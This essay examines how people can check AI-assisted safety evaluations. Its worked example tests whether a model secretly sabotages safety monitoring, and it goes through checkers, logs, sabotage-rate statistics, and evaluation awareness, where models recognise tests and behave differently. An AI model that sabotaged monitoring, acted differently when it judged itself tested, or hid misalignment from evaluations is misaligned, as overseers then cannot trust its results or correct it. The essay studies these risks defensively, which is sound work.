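Some people argue that we don't need to verify an AI system's alignment before letting it do safety research. Scientists constantly rely on results they haven't reproduced, because their colleagues can question the work and hold its authors responsible. On this view, we should state the conditions for delegating research to an AI system. It must be able to handle cases that its rules don't settle, and do so predictably, and people must be able to find and correct its mistakes.

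This is a more realistic goal than proving that a system is perfectly aligned, and it allows for the fact that no set of rules covers every case. It also gives people something narrower to verify, but they still have to check that the system meets the conditions. If the system behaves differently when it detects a test, people can't easily establish that it is predictable or find the mistakes they need to correct.

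### Following one assessment from code to conclusion

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model secretly weakens safety monitoring during routine work. An AI agent writes 1,000 test situations and the code to run them. An AI reviewer reads the transcripts and finds no sabotage, and the company concludes that the risk is low.

| Step | What a small checker could establish | What an AI reviewer could add | What people still have to judge |
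|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | The code meets its specification | Faults the specification doesn't cover, such as clues that reveal the test | Whether the test measures what matters |
| Logs | The stated model wrote the transcripts, and no registered run is missing | Which transcripts show sabotage | Whether the reviewer is right, from a sample |
| Statistics | The calculations are correct | Whether the method suits the data | Which results depend on one another |
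| Interpretation | Very little | Other explanations and ways to test them | Whether the model will behave the same way in real use |
| Overall judgment | The stated probabilities combine as claimed | Gaps and contradictions | Which evidence could fail together, and how much risk to accept |

A small checker is most useful for the code and the logs. A proof checker could confirm that the program counts every result. If the company registers each run in advance and publishes a hash of its log, the agent can't drop or alter a bad result without being detected. Succinct proofs could show that the new model, not a safer one, wrote a sample of the transcripts.

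The statistics look equally mechanical, but they depend on judgments made elsewhere. If a model sabotages none of 1,000 independent tasks, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sabotage rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If the AI reviewer notices only 70% of sabotage, the upper limit on the sabotage rate rises to about 0.43%. If the 1,000 situations are variations on ten templates, and the model always behaves the same way within a template, they amount to only ten tests, and the limit is about 26% even with a perfect reviewer. A small program can do each calculation without error, but it can't determine which one applies. Even a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 acts of sabotage in ten million tasks.

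Interpreting the results is harder, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted differently as a result. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the good results.

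Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases an overall judgment on several weaker claims. One of its eight main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims put the same danger at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the new models, and tests of those models. Combining weaker claims into a stronger one is reasonable if they are unlikely to be wrong together. But if several generations of models could hide the same misalignment from similar tests, both the experience with earlier models and the new tests would be falsely reassuring.

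The risk report also includes a review by Claude. Such reviews can be useful when they raise objections that people can investigate. For example, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, another Claude model pointed out that Anthropic had prepared an earlier assessment under time pressure. But Claude's approval of an assessment of Claude models gives people little to check.

Nobody knows how well people make these judgments themselves. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without warning and see whether they notice, but says the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. A workable version would be valuable because people now have the final say, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

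In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Safety research therefore does get some feedback from real incidents, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about a model whose first noticeable failure is a catastrophe.
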